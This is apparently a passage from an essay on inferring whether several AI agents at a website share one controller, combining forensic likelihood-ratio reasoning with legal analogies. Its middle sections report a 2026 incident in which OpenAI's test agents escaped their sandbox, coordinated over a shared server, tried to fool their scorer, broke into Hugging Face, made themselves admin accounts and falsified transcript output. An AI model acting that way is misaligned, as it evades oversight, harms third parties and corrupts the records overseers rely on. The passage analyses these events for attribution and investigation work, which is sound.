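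*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden patterns that an owner deliberately builds into an agent's choice of actions, so that the owner can later show that a disputed log came from that agent. This helps owners who want others to recognise their agents, but an operator with two secret accounts has no reason to add such a pattern.

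In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't need the operator's cooperation. They argue that websites see an agent's actions and model providers see the customer's account, but neither has a technical way to connect the two. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

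Chocron and colleagues use a canary, a distinctive piece of content that an agent will read and pass to its model, such as an unusual reference code in a support message. An authorised party, such as a platform's abuse team, then asks the model provider to search its logs for that code around the time the agent read it. They report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to evade it. A determined operator could filter out strange codes, so they also tested canaries made from properties that the agent needs for its task, such as a page's subject and layout.

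The shop could use this method to compare its two accounts by showing each one a different code. If the provider found both codes under the same customer account, that would link the two shop accounts without any analysis of their behaviour. The method doesn't work for agents whose operators run their own models. Even when it works, the customer account may belong to a reseller, like the one in Anthropic's case, and be used by thousands of unrelated people.

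## Common control and other causes of matching behaviour

If the shop's administrator finds a real link between the two accounts, the next step is to identify its cause. Shared software or a copied prompt can link two accounts as surely as a shared operator can, but neither amounts to common control.

Rule 405 under the US Securities Act of 1933 defines control as "the possession, direct or indirect, of the power to direct or cause the direction" of a person's management and policies. A "person" can be a company, and the power can come from voting shares, a contract or something else.

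The rule concerns companies, but much of it also fits agents. Control of agents is the power to decide what they do, usually by setting their tasks, changing their configuration or stopping them. Someone can have this power without using it, and can hold it indirectly. For example, a retailer that pays a contractor to run ten agents may control them without ever accessing the software.

Different parties can control different things about the same agent. OpenAI can change the software behind every customer's ChatGPT Agent, but each customer decides whether to use it to buy boots. If someone is buying up all the size 38 boots, the administrator wants to know who chose that task. A claim of common control should therefore specify what the party controls, which for the shop's two accounts means the tasks.

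### Links that resemble control

| Link | Meaning | Example without common control |
|---|---|---|
| Common origin | One developer made the agents, or one is a copy of another | A developer sells two agents and keeps no access to them |
| Common software | The agents use the same model, harness or browser | Two strangers download Browser Use |
| Common instructions | The agents have the same prompt | Two strangers copy a prompt from a tutorial |
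| Coordination | The agents adjust their actions to one another | Two owners' agents divide a list of products between them |
| Common ownership | One party owns the agents or their accounts | A company rents out two accounts to separate customers |

Two agents can also be under common control without any of these links. A thief who steals the passwords to two strangers' agents controls both, even if the agents have different software, instructions and owners.

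A simple test separates control from the rest: could one party change what all the agents do tomorrow?

### Four groups of ten agents

Suppose ten accounts at the shop all open the newest listings first and return every thirty minutes. At least four situations could produce that log.

In the simplest case, one operator runs all ten agents. They are under common control because she can send them after boots today and bags tomorrow. If she has kept the default settings, her control may not show in how the agents click or wait. It's more likely to show when she changes their target. If all ten switch from boots to bags within a few minutes, and nothing in the shop has changed, a common controller is a good explanation.

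If ten customers of one product run the agents, no customer can redirect the other nine customers' agents. The vendor can change the software, and an update might make all ten agents start pasting text instead of typing it at once. A simultaneous change in how accounts act therefore tends to point to the vendor, while one in what they look for tends to point to an operator. Neither sign is conclusive. A vendor can change a default search, and a sale on bags can lead ten unrelated customers to send their agents looking for bags at the same time.

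Ten strangers may instead have copied one published prompt. Its author wrote all ten agents' instructions but can't change the copies, so the author doesn't control the agents. Control is less clear if the agents download the prompt from the author's page before every run. The author could then redirect all ten by editing the page, although each owner could still stop their own agent. Until the author edits the page, the shop's log would look the same in both cases.

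Finally, the agents may coordinate without anyone telling them to. One agent might post a product review saying that new listings appear at ten past the hour. The other nine read it and start arriving at ten past. The agents' visits now depend on one another, but if the agents have ten different owners, nobody can direct them all. If one operator owns all ten and knows nothing about the review, they are under common control, but the operator didn't tell them to arrive together. Something like this happened on a much larger scale in July 2026.

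### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The agents worked from many short-lived computing environments, and the attack log held more than 17,000 events. From this evidence, Hugging Face said the agents appeared to run on a harness built for security research. It didn't know which model they used, and it named no operator.

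The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from the isolated environment where they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says its investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. They found login credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the same account and the network name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

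These matches involved credentials, an account and a server name. Neither company reports using the agents' pauses, order of actions or retries to identify OpenAI. A program that the agents left on Hugging Face's machines fetched new commands every five seconds. That interval could have helped to group the affected machines, but anyone can write a program that checks every five seconds.

The outside account belonged to an unrelated user whose login details were already exposed on the internet. An investigator who assumed that the registered owner controlled the account would have accused a victim.

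METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents came to act together. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software from the same server. Some noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

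Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would show how the scorer worked. When one agent posted a working attack, hundreds dropped other projects to use it. An outsider could easily have mistaken this for hundreds of agents obeying an order.

One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it. But its share of assignments fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became more active, and the agents sometimes came into conflict. The agent was influential, but these findings are weak evidence that it could direct the whole group.

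OpenAI had much more power over the agents. It had chosen their models, tasks and tools, and it could stop them. After making the connection, it ended the test and disabled 311 file collections the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

So the agents were under common control, but OpenAI, which controlled them, did not direct the attack and calls their actions unintended. Its staff had learned on 27 June that agents in an earlier run of the test were using the server as a message board. They could have intervened, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

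OpenAI's ability to shut the agents down once it knew they were responsible for the intrusion is good evidence that it had kept much of its control over them. That control was incomplete. The agents had escaped their isolation and created administrator accounts for themselves, and for about a week after the intrusion, nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so the company couldn't use its power over them to end the attack.

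OpenAI also contributed to the coordination, without ordering it, by training the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The agents' common origin therefore explains part of the coordination. Agents of the same model might have cooperated similarly if they had belonged to different customers and found a shared message board.

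Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which gave METR the messages and about 1,300 transcripts and could redact non-public information from METR's report. Some of the records are also unreliable, because agents falsified the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small tests. The link to OpenAI is still very well supported, because OpenAI admitted it and Hugging Face independently found matching details. The claim that nobody ordered the attack depends more on OpenAI's records, though the agents' reasoning in the transcripts supports it.

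In METR's account, a large share of the agents in two batches stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, although the batches had started at different times. The stop is unexplained, but it suggests that the agents depended on something in common, such as a host, a scheduler or an operator. This kind of evidence might have been useful, but it wouldn't settle who controlled the agents, because a failure at a cloud company could stop many customers' agents at once.

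### Parallel conduct in competition law

Courts face a similar problem when competing companies behave alike. Two petrol stations that raise their prices on the same morning may have made an illegal agreement, or they may both be paying more for fuel.

US law doesn't treat parallel behaviour alone as proof of agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court said it had never held that parallel behaviour conclusively establishes agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court held that parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy were not enough even to let the case proceed, since each company had obvious reasons to stay in its own territory. The European Court of Justice similarly held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel conduct proves collusion only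 if collusion is the only plausible explanation.

American courts look for evidence beyond the matching behaviour itself, which lawyers call plus factors. One is conduct that would harm a company unless its competitors did the same. Similarly, some agents in the Hugging Face incident volunteered for experiments that could have ruined their own chance of passing the test, because the results might help the others. That is hard to explain if each agent was working independently on its own task.

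However, a plus factor of this kind is evidence of coordination, which competition law distinguishes from control. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under the main US law against collusion, because they are one enterprise and an agreement requires at least two independent parties. Evidence that two agents have an arrangement is therefore consistent with either two cooperating operators or one who runs both.

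### From a match to a controller

The administrator's inference from matching behaviour to common control depends on four premises:

1. Each source's behaviour stays recognisable from one session to the next.
2. Behaviour differs between controllers, even when they use the same software.
3. No common cause explains the match better than common control does.
4. The match is neither imitation nor chance.

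If all four are true, common control is probably the explanation. If any is false, the accounts may still have the same controller, but the match is no longer good evidence of it.

There is good evidence that an agent's behaviour stays stable when little else changes. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, Claude, ChatGPT and Skyvern each made nearly the same number of key presses and mouse movements from run to run. Some human habits seem to last much longer. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) of more than 150,000 people over two years, which found that people's browsing behaviour was highly distinctive and changed only slowly over months.

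However, the agents repeated one prompt on one website. In other settings, agents can quickly change what they do. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents were looking for legitimate solutions to their tasks on the first evening of the message board. By 10 July, most messages were about tricking the scorer, and by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% were about attacking Hugging Face. Smaller habits, such as pauses between actions, may have stayed the same, but METR didn't study them.

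Crichton and colleagues also provide the best reason to expect controllers to differ. They combined browser details with behaviour and distinguished between 100,000 people with an F1 of 0.869. If controllers are that distinctive, two accounts with the same habits probably have the same controller.

But those people did their own browsing. When someone delegates a task to an agent, the software does the clicking and scrolling in its own way. The person may still choose which sites the agent visits, when it works and what it looks for. Those choices are the most likely to reveal an operator, but they change with every new task. Without a direct test of operators who use the same software, this premise is the least supported of the four.

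### Ruling out common causes

The best way to defend the premise about common causes is to test them one at a time.

| Common cause | Match it can produce | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Product defaults | Pauses, retries, typing method | Other accounts that use the product match too |
| Published prompt | Order of work, check times | The prompt is public, and accounts with no other connection follow it |
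| Browser or host | Connection details, speed | The match disappears when an agent moves to another host |
| Outside event | Actions at the same moment | Uninvolved accounts react at the same moment |
| Reseller or proxy | Network address, payment details | Accounts behind it have unrelated tasks |
| Shared messages | A new method that spreads within hours | The agents can read one another's text |

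Website operators can make some of these comparisons themselves. For example, the shop's administrator can check whether other accounts that appear to run the same product also return every thirty minutes.

Finding a common cause for matching behaviour removes a reason to believe that the accounts share a controller, but it isn't evidence that they are independent. For example, one operator's ten agents may match only because they all use the same product's defaults.

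Testing causes one at a time can never cover every possible cause. The administrator can't rule out a prompt that circulates in a private chat group, or a hosting company that gives its customers the same modified browser. A more cautious premise would be only that common control explains the match better than the causes tested so far.

### Three rivals with similar network fingerprints

A common cause of matching behaviour is easy to overlook. When Kang and colleagues tested the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents, the three had nearly identical connection details and headers. The researchers suggest that the agents "may share common infrastructure or underlying system components", which would be interesting because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are competitors. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment offers a simpler explanation.

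All six agents in the test used browsers based on Chromium. One of them was AutoGen, an open-source framework that Kang and colleagues set up themselves, and it shared several of the features that made the three company agents look alike:

| Feature | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT | AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the same encryption method, ChaCha20 | All connections | All connections | 98% | 93% |
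| Priority given to the third request on a connection | 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Browser announced that it had no visible window | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Request stated a preferred language | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

AutoGen differed in other ways. For example, its requests usually named Microsoft's Edge browser and included an extra header. But if an open-source framework can have the features in the table, those features don't require infrastructure belonging to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. A standard browser on similar machines could produce them.

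The choice of encryption method probably reflects the machine running the browser, since Chromium tends to prefer ChaCha20 on machines without hardware support for the main alternative, AES. Kang and colleagues don't say where each agent's browser ran. The Claude and Gemini models they name are available to developers through an API. Such models typically return an instruction, such as a click at a certain point, and the developer's software carries it out in a browser the developer supplies. If the researchers supplied the browsers for both agents, the similarity may come from their own setup.

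The researchers repeated the classification without features that could reveal the source of the traffic, such as the stated browser and the order of headers. The average F1 fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.711 for connection details and from 0.790 to 0.741 for headers, which suggests that the classifier didn't depend entirely on those features. This doesn't explain why three agents looked alike, and the list of removed features doesn't include the order of encryption methods, although the host may determine that order.

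A better test would be to run each agent on two different hosts, and to run an ordinary scripted browser, with no language model, on the same machines. If the script had the same network fingerprint as Claude and Gemini, the browser and host would be enough to explain why the two agents match.

Even if the three companies shared infrastructure, they might only be renting browsers from the same supplier. That supplier could update or shut down the browsers, but wouldn't necessarily decide what Claude or ChatGPT did with them. Kang and colleagues make no claim about common control and acknowledge that their framework can't tell identical systems apart.

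### Imitation and false flags

A match can also be a false flag, a deliberate attempt to make an action look like someone else's. Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics, contained a record of build tools that matched malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky found that the record didn't fit the rest of the program and concluded that someone had forged it. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

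Agents' behaviour may be even easier to copy. Anyone can imitate a Browser Use agent by running Browser Use with a published prompt and the same thirty-minute schedule. Behaviour that comes from public software is therefore poor evidence against imitation, however distinctive the software is.

Imitating people is harder. Kang and colleagues estimate that an agent would need moderate effort to fake a person's timing and request headers, more to reproduce fine details of human behaviour, and the most to change how its browser sets up encrypted connections. They didn't test these estimates. They also cite research from 2013 that found signs of imitation within a single session, but it studied programs that mimicked another program's traffic without running that program. An impostor who runs the genuine harness doesn't have to mimic its traffic, so there may be no inconsistency to find.

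The strongest argument against imitation is that an impostor usually can't see the habits they would need to copy. The shop can record that both accounts pause for seven seconds and always open the eleventh listing first, but a stranger normally can't. If those habits come from a private prompt, the impostor would have to obtain the prompt, the shop's records or the agent's logs. Imitation is more plausible when the suspected impostor has access to any of these, or when the supposed operator publishes everything about the agent.

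Logs can also contain decoy activity, which Hugging Face had to separate from the real effects of the attack. An agent may also alter its own account of its actions, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified transcripts. The shop's server log is safer to rely on, provided the agent can't change it.

Chance is the remaining alternative, and how plausible it is depends partly on how many accounts the administrator has compared.

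### Different behaviour under one controller

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two accounts are independent because they behave differently. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, an administrator who made this mistake would have counted six operators when there was only one, the research team.

An operator can make two agents look different by moving one to another free harness, which was enough to defeat the first classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained. The agents can also differ when the operator is not trying to hide its control of both. A company might use one product to browse and another to write code, or have one agent find shoes and another pay for them.

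Differences in behaviour between accounts are slightly better evidence of independence when operators have no reason to vary their agents. If a shop knew that most of its customers ran several identical agents, two accounts that behaved differently would be less likely to share a controller. But this reasoning is weakest for the people an administrator most wants to catch, because anyone hiding ten accounts has a reason to make them behave differently.

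To find a common controller behind dissimilar agents, an investigator has to look for what they still share. OpenAI's agents ran on at least two models and used hundreds of pseudonyms on their message board. A set of stolen credentials, an account where the agents had stored their files, and the name of a server linked them to OpenAI.

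## How strongly a match supports common control

Even after the administrator has tested every common cause anyone can think of, common control may be the best explanation for the match and still be improbable. Its probability depends partly on the match and partly on how likely the two accounts were to share a controller before anyone compared them.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Let $C$ be the hypothesis that one party controls both accounts, $U$ the hypothesis that unrelated parties control them, and $E$ the matching behaviour. Then

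$$\underbrace{\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(U\mid E)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(C)}{P(U)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid U)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Matching traces do not by themselves show that one party probably controls both accounts, because that also depends on the prior odds, which are the odds of common control before the comparison. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, a match with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to posterior odds of 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, the same match raises them to only 1 to 100, a probability of 1%.

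The formula applies to traces of any kind. For example, *Evaluation of distance-based approaches for forensic comparison* (2023) uses it to assess whether two samples of hand odour came from the same person.

Forensic experts usually report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, suggests words for ratios of different sizes. A ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak" support for one hypothesis over the other, one between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong", and one between 10,000 and a million is "very strong".

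Even very strong support doesn't make a hypothesis probable. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, recommends that experts warn of this in their reports. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for US judges, uses blood types to illustrate the mistake of treating strong support as high probability. Suppose police find A-positive blood at a crime scene and arrest a man with that blood type, which 30% of the population has. The 30% is the chance that a random innocent person would match, not the chance that the man is innocent. In a city of a million people, 300,000 would match, and nearly all of them would be innocent.

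### Searching 10,000 accounts

Prior odds are especially low when nobody suspected the two accounts until a comparison of every account with every other matched them. If the shop has 10,000 accounts, there are $10{,}000 \times 9{,}999/2 = 49{,}995{,}000$ pairs. Suppose one operator controls 20 of the accounts and every other account has its own operator. Only $20 \times 19/2 = 190$ pairs share a controller, so the prior odds for a random pair are about 1 to 263,000.

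Suppose also that the shop's method links 90% of the pairs that share a controller and wrongly links one in 10,000 of the others.

| | Pairs | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Same controller | 190 | 171 |
| Different controllers | 49,994,810 | About 5,000 |

Only 3.3% of the links are right, and the formula gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio of a link is $0.9/0.0001 = 9{,}000$, which ENFSI would call strong support, but the posterior odds that the link is right are only 1 to 29. At a ratio of about 263,000, which ENFSI would call very strong support, the odds would be even and half the links would still be wrong.

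| Share of links that are right | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest acceptable false-match rate | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 263,000 | 1 in 292,000 | 171 |
| 90% | 2.4 million | 1 in 2.6 million | 19 |
| 99% | 26 million | 1 in 29 million | 2 |

The administrator could look for groups of linked accounts instead of single pairs. If false links fell at random, three unrelated accounts would rarely all match one another. Among 10,000 accounts, the expected number of such trios would be about 0.17. The operator's 20 accounts, with 171 links among them, would be easy to spot.

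But false links often aren't spread randomly. Suppose 100 unrelated customers use the same harness with the same published prompt, and the method can't tell their agents apart. They produce $100 \times 99/2 = 4{,}950$ false links, nearly all of the 5,000 in the example. The administrator would find a dense group five times the size of the real operator's. The average false-match rate can therefore be low even when false matches are almost certain within one group of customers.

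A narrower search has much better prior odds. Suppose payment records have shown that one account belongs to an operator with 20 accounts. Of the other 9,999 accounts, 19 belong to that operator, so the prior odds for each are 19 to 9,980, or about 1 to 525.

### Class and individual characteristics

Forensic scientists distinguish features shared by a class of objects from features that point to one object. The US National Institute of Justice defines class characteristics as measurable features that come from design choices made before manufacture. All guns of one model may leave the same broad pattern of marks on a bullet, while scratches from a flaw in one barrel may be unique to that gun.

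Most of the habits that researchers have measured in agents are class characteristics, such as a harness's typing method and default retries. A signed identity that all of a provider's customers share is also a class characteristic. Even an operator's private prompt isn't strictly individual, because the operator can sell or leak it, but the class of people who have it may be very small.

The National Academies guide points out that "match" can mean either that two items belong to the same class or that they have the same source. It also warns that a method may be valid for deciding whether two bullets came from the same model of gun but not whether they came from the same gun. The experiments that identified AI models and products from behaviour have the same limit, since their classifiers learned to recognise which model or product an agent used, and two agents can share that without being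 under common control.

Weaker wording doesn't solve the problem. An internal FBI study re-examined 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had described as "associated" after microscopic comparison. DNA tests showed that nine pairs came from different sources.

### Counting one cause three times

According to NIJ, a considerable amount of class evidence can be worth as much as one piece of individual evidence. The several matching habits the administrator has found may therefore be stronger evidence together, but habits with the same cause add very little to one another.

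Suppose the seven-second pauses, the doubling retries and the half-hourly visits each appear in one in 100 unrelated agents, and one operator's agents always share them. Each pattern then has a likelihood ratio of 100. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000,000, but this is correct only if the patterns are independent among unrelated agents. If one harness, used by one in 100 agents, produces all three, every agent with the first pattern also has the other two, and the combined ratio is still 100.

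| Assumption | Chance that an unrelated agent has all three habits | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The habits are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One harness produces all three | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| One harness produces all three, and the rival hypothesis is another operator of that harness | About 1 | About 1 |

The Forensic Science Regulator calls this mistake double-counting. To avoid it, the analyst has to ask how common each further habit is among agents that already have the earlier ones:

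$$P(E_1, E_2, E_3 \mid U) = P(E_1 \mid U)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1, U)\,P(E_3 \mid E_1, E_2, U)$$

Suppose 1% of unrelated agents have the first habit, 90% of those also have the second, and 90% of the agents with both have the third. The chance that an unrelated agent has all three is $0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.0081$. If agents under common control always share all three, the likelihood ratio is 123. The first habit alone gives a ratio of 100, so the second and third together raise it by less than a quarter.

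A matching habit with a different cause can add much more support for common control. If both accounts also open the eleventh listing first, and only one in 50 users of the harness has an agent that does so, that match has a likelihood ratio of up to 50, even against the hypothesis that the accounts belong to different users of the same harness.

### Choosing the comparison population

The likelihood ratio for the same three habits fell from 100 to 1 when the rival hypothesis changed from any unrelated agent to an agent with the same harness. An administrator who is unsure which comparison to use can combine them. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016), the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis is a weighted average over the possible explanations:

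$$P(E\mid U) = \sum_j w_j\,P(E\mid U_j)$$

Each $U_j$ is one way the accounts could be unrelated, and $w_j$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. If the harness always produces the three habits and other harnesses never do, $P(E\mid U)$ equals the share of unrelated agents that use the harness. The ratio is 100 if that share is 1%, but 5 if 20% of the agents that shop for boots use the harness.

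A badly chosen population can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If only a tenth of the shop's accounts belong to agents, comparing the two accounts with all accounts, including people's, raises the ratio from 100 to 1,000. The extra factor of ten shows only that both accounts belong to agents, which the administrator already knew. ENFSI warns that a vague rival hypothesis, such as "he has nothing to do with it", may give the highest possible ratio. It tells experts to choose the rival hypothesis most relevant to the case.

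The prior odds and the likelihood ratio must refer to the same population. Suppose the operator with 20 accounts, from the earlier example, uses a harness on all of them that one in 100 unrelated accounts also uses. When the administrator starts from one known account, the prior odds for each other account are 19 to 9,980. The harness match has a likelihood ratio of 100, so the posterior odds are about 19 to 100, a probability of 16%. If the administrator instead considers only accounts that use the harness, the prior odds are about 19 to 100, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability is still 16%.

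An administrator who narrowed the search to users of the harness and then multiplied by 100 would get odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. This is double-counting again, because the administrator has already used the harness to shorten the list of candidates.

### Estimating a ratio from event logs

*Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of User-Event Data* points out that much research in digital forensics concerns how to extract information from devices rather than how strongly that information supports a common source. Galbraith and Smyth (2017) studied the second question using seven days of computer activity from 28 people. They scored pairs of event logs for similarity in timing, then compared how often each score occurred among pairs from the same person and among pairs from two different people. The ratio of those two frequencies is a score-based likelihood ratio. The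 scores distinguished the two kinds of pair well.

However, 28 people form only 378 pairs. Even if a method made no false matches among them, its actual false-match rate could be as high as about 0.8%. The search of 10,000 accounts needs a rate below one in 292,000 to get half its links right. To demonstrate this, the shop would need about 876,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches. About 1,325 accounts would provide that many pairs, but the shop would have to know that the accounts were all unrelated. In practice, it would need even more accounts, because pairs that share an account aren't independent.

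When no comparison population is available, an analyst can estimate a coincidental match probability by repeatedly rearranging the sessions in one log at random and counting how often the result resembles the other log as closely as the original did. CSAFE, a US research centre, summarises later work by Galbraith, Smyth and Stern in *Quantifying the Association Between Discrete Event Time Series* (2020). The summary reports accurate results from this method but says that the population-based ratio is still preferable and that both methods need more testing before forensic examiners use them. When the method is applied to agents, a shared hourly schedule can also make two unrelated logs look linked.

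A ratio for two anonymous accounts also differs from a ratio for an account and a known operator. The first compares "these accounts share some controller" with "they don't". If the known operator is Alice, the second uses records of her other agents to compare "this account belongs to Alice" with "it belongs to somebody else". *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019), a paper on forensic statistics, tests the first ratio as a substitute for the second and reports that it was sometimes too low but had a marked tendency to be too high.

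Specialists disagree about what to do without good data. ENFSI allows experts to assign probabilities from experience if others can examine the basis for them. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects personal probabilities and treats the ratio as an unknown quantity that experts should estimate from samples, with a stated margin of error. The Forensic Science Regulator allows experts who rely only on experience to describe the strength of the evidence in words, but says nobody should convert those words back into a number. It also considers a ratio above 1,000 unlikely for a single observation without relevant, high-quality data.

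The stricter position seems right for agents, at least for now. An administrator who has never seen two accounts so alike has usually seen accounts on only one website, and may not have known who controlled most of them. That experience can justify further investigation, but not a ratio of 263,000.

### Error rates that stop being accurate

A measured ratio can become wrong when the software changes. Suppose the method links 90% of an operator's session pairs from the same week, but only 30% when an update falls between the two sessions. If the false-match rate stays at one in 10,000, the ratio drops from 9,000 to 3,000. An update can also make a rare habit common. A retry schedule used by one in 100 agents has a ratio of up to 100, but if it becomes the default for a fifth of all agents, that maximum falls to 5. The administrator therefore needs comparison data from the same period as the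 suspicious sessions.

Short traces also reduce the likelihood ratio. After a few clicks, a fifth of unrelated agents might look the same as the suspect, so a match would have a ratio of at most 5. A longer trace might reduce that share to one in 100. A short trace may also miss some habits entirely. For example, if neither account encountered an error, the administrator has no evidence about their retries and shouldn't count them as matching.

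Differences in behaviour also count as evidence. Suppose two agents with the same controller have the same return interval 80% of the time, while unrelated agents do so 5% of the time. If the intervals differ, the likelihood ratio is $0.2/0.95 = 0.21$. Multiplying this by a ratio of 50 from an independent match gives about 10. An administrator who reported only the match would overstate the evidence by a factor of about five.

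In an example from ENFSI, the police allege that a suspect kicked in a double-glazed window, and the examiner expects to find many fragments of both panes on his clothes. The examiner finds only two fragments, both indistinguishable from the glass of one pane. It would be misleading to ask only whether those two fragments came from that pane, and no longer whether the suspect kicked in the window, because the missing glass is evidence in his favour. To prevent this, ENFSI asks examiners to write down their hypotheses and expectations before they look at the results.

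If an administrator examines 20 independent habits, each shared by one in 100 unrelated agents, the chance that two unrelated accounts match on at least one is 18%. The original false-match rate no longer applies if the administrator then reports only the matching habit, or lowers the threshold for a match until a suspected pair qualifies. One solution is to choose the habits and the threshold on one set of sessions and test them on another.

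Some extra comparisons are easy to overlook. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) examines attempts to match a cut wire to the tool that cut it. A single examination involves many comparisons, and each adds another chance of a false match. The rate of mistaken identifications could be one in ten or more, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln (2024).

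An analyst who slides one account's log along another's to find the best alignment also increases the chance of a false match, because each alignment is another comparison. If each alignment has a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, trying 50 independent alignments for every pair instead of one raises the expected number of false links among the 10,000 accounts from about 5,000 to about 249,000. According to SciTechDaily, Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that anyone who searches a database report the number of items searched, comparisons made and results returned.

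An error rate from another website may not apply to the shop. In the experiments on identifying models and products, accuracy fell sharply when the task or site changed. The rate also depends on how many of the customers' agents use the same harness. A method might make one false match in 10,000 on a site where agents use hundreds of different harnesses, and one in 50 on a site where most use the same one. The shop should measure the rate on its own accounts, and separately for each popular product.

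### Evidence that does not depend on the rhythm

A different kind of evidence can raise the odds much faster. After the harness match, the odds that another account shared the known operator's controller were 19 to 100. A shared payment card would have a likelihood ratio of 5,000 if half of the operator's account pairs share a card, compared with one in 10,000 unrelated pairs. Finding that the two accounts used the same card would then raise the odds to about 950 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

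This works because the harness doesn't determine who pays. But payment records can also mislead. If the card belongs to a reseller and one in ten unrelated pairs share it, the likelihood ratio is only 5 and the probability of common control is 49%.

| Evidence | Relation to the rhythm | Explanation without common control |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Independent | A reseller or a shared company card |
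| Shared credentials | Usually independent | Theft or resale |
| Operator's logs | Independent if they record who sent the commands | A contractor or reseller who acts for several clients |
| Private configuration | Often causes the rhythm | A leaked or purchased copy |
| Confirmed prediction | Depends on behaviour, but uses new observations | An event that affects other accounts too |

An operator's logs are the most direct evidence of common control, because they can show that one person gave both agents their tasks. They are also the hardest to obtain, since the shop normally has no access to them.

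Private configuration needs more care because it can explain the matching behaviour. Suppose investigators find the same unpublished prompt behind both accounts, and it tells the agents to return every thirty minutes and open the eleventh listing first. The shared prompt is good evidence of a connection, but it also explains both habits, so the administrator should use the prompt's likelihood ratio without multiplying it by the ratios for the habits.

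A prediction is useful only if it is unlikely to come true under the rival explanations. Predicting that both accounts will return in thirty minutes is a poor test, because a shared default would produce the same result. It would be better to limit one account's purchases and predict that the other will take over its unfinished orders within ten minutes. If that would happen 80% of the time under common control and 5% of the time otherwise, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability of common control from 16% to 75%. The administrator should record the prediction beforehand, count failures as well as successes, and check whether uninvolved accounts did the same thing.

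The independence of the evidence also depends on the investigators. The Forensic Science Regulator says experts shouldn't see information that is irrelevant to their task. An analyst who knows that two accounts share a payment card may be more willing to accept an ambiguous timing match, in which case the match is no longer independent of the card evidence. It is safer for one person to score the traces and another to examine the payments.

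### How much evidence an action requires

The administrator doesn't need the same degree of confidence for every response. If $B$ is the benefit of acting on a correct link and $H$ is the harm of acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile when

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(U\mid E)} > \frac{H}{B}$$

The harms in this table are invented, and a real service would have to estimate its own. The last two columns show the total likelihood ratio needed after a blind search of 10,000 accounts and after a search that starts from one account known to belong to the 20-account operator.

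| Action | $H/B$ | Probability needed | Ratio needed, blind search | Ratio needed, known account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further monitoring | 0.1 | 9% | 26,000 | 53 |
| Temporary rate limit | 1 | 50% | 263,000 | 525 |
| Closing accounts | 20 | 95% | 5.3 million | 10,500 |
| Public accusation | 1,000 | 99.9% | 263 million | 525,000 |

A behavioural match can reasonably help investigators decide which accounts to examine next. The Forensic Science Regulator separates investigative opinions, which suggest possible explanations, from evaluative ones, which assess how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another. Without a tested likelihood ratio, a match in timing is useful mainly for investigative opinions.

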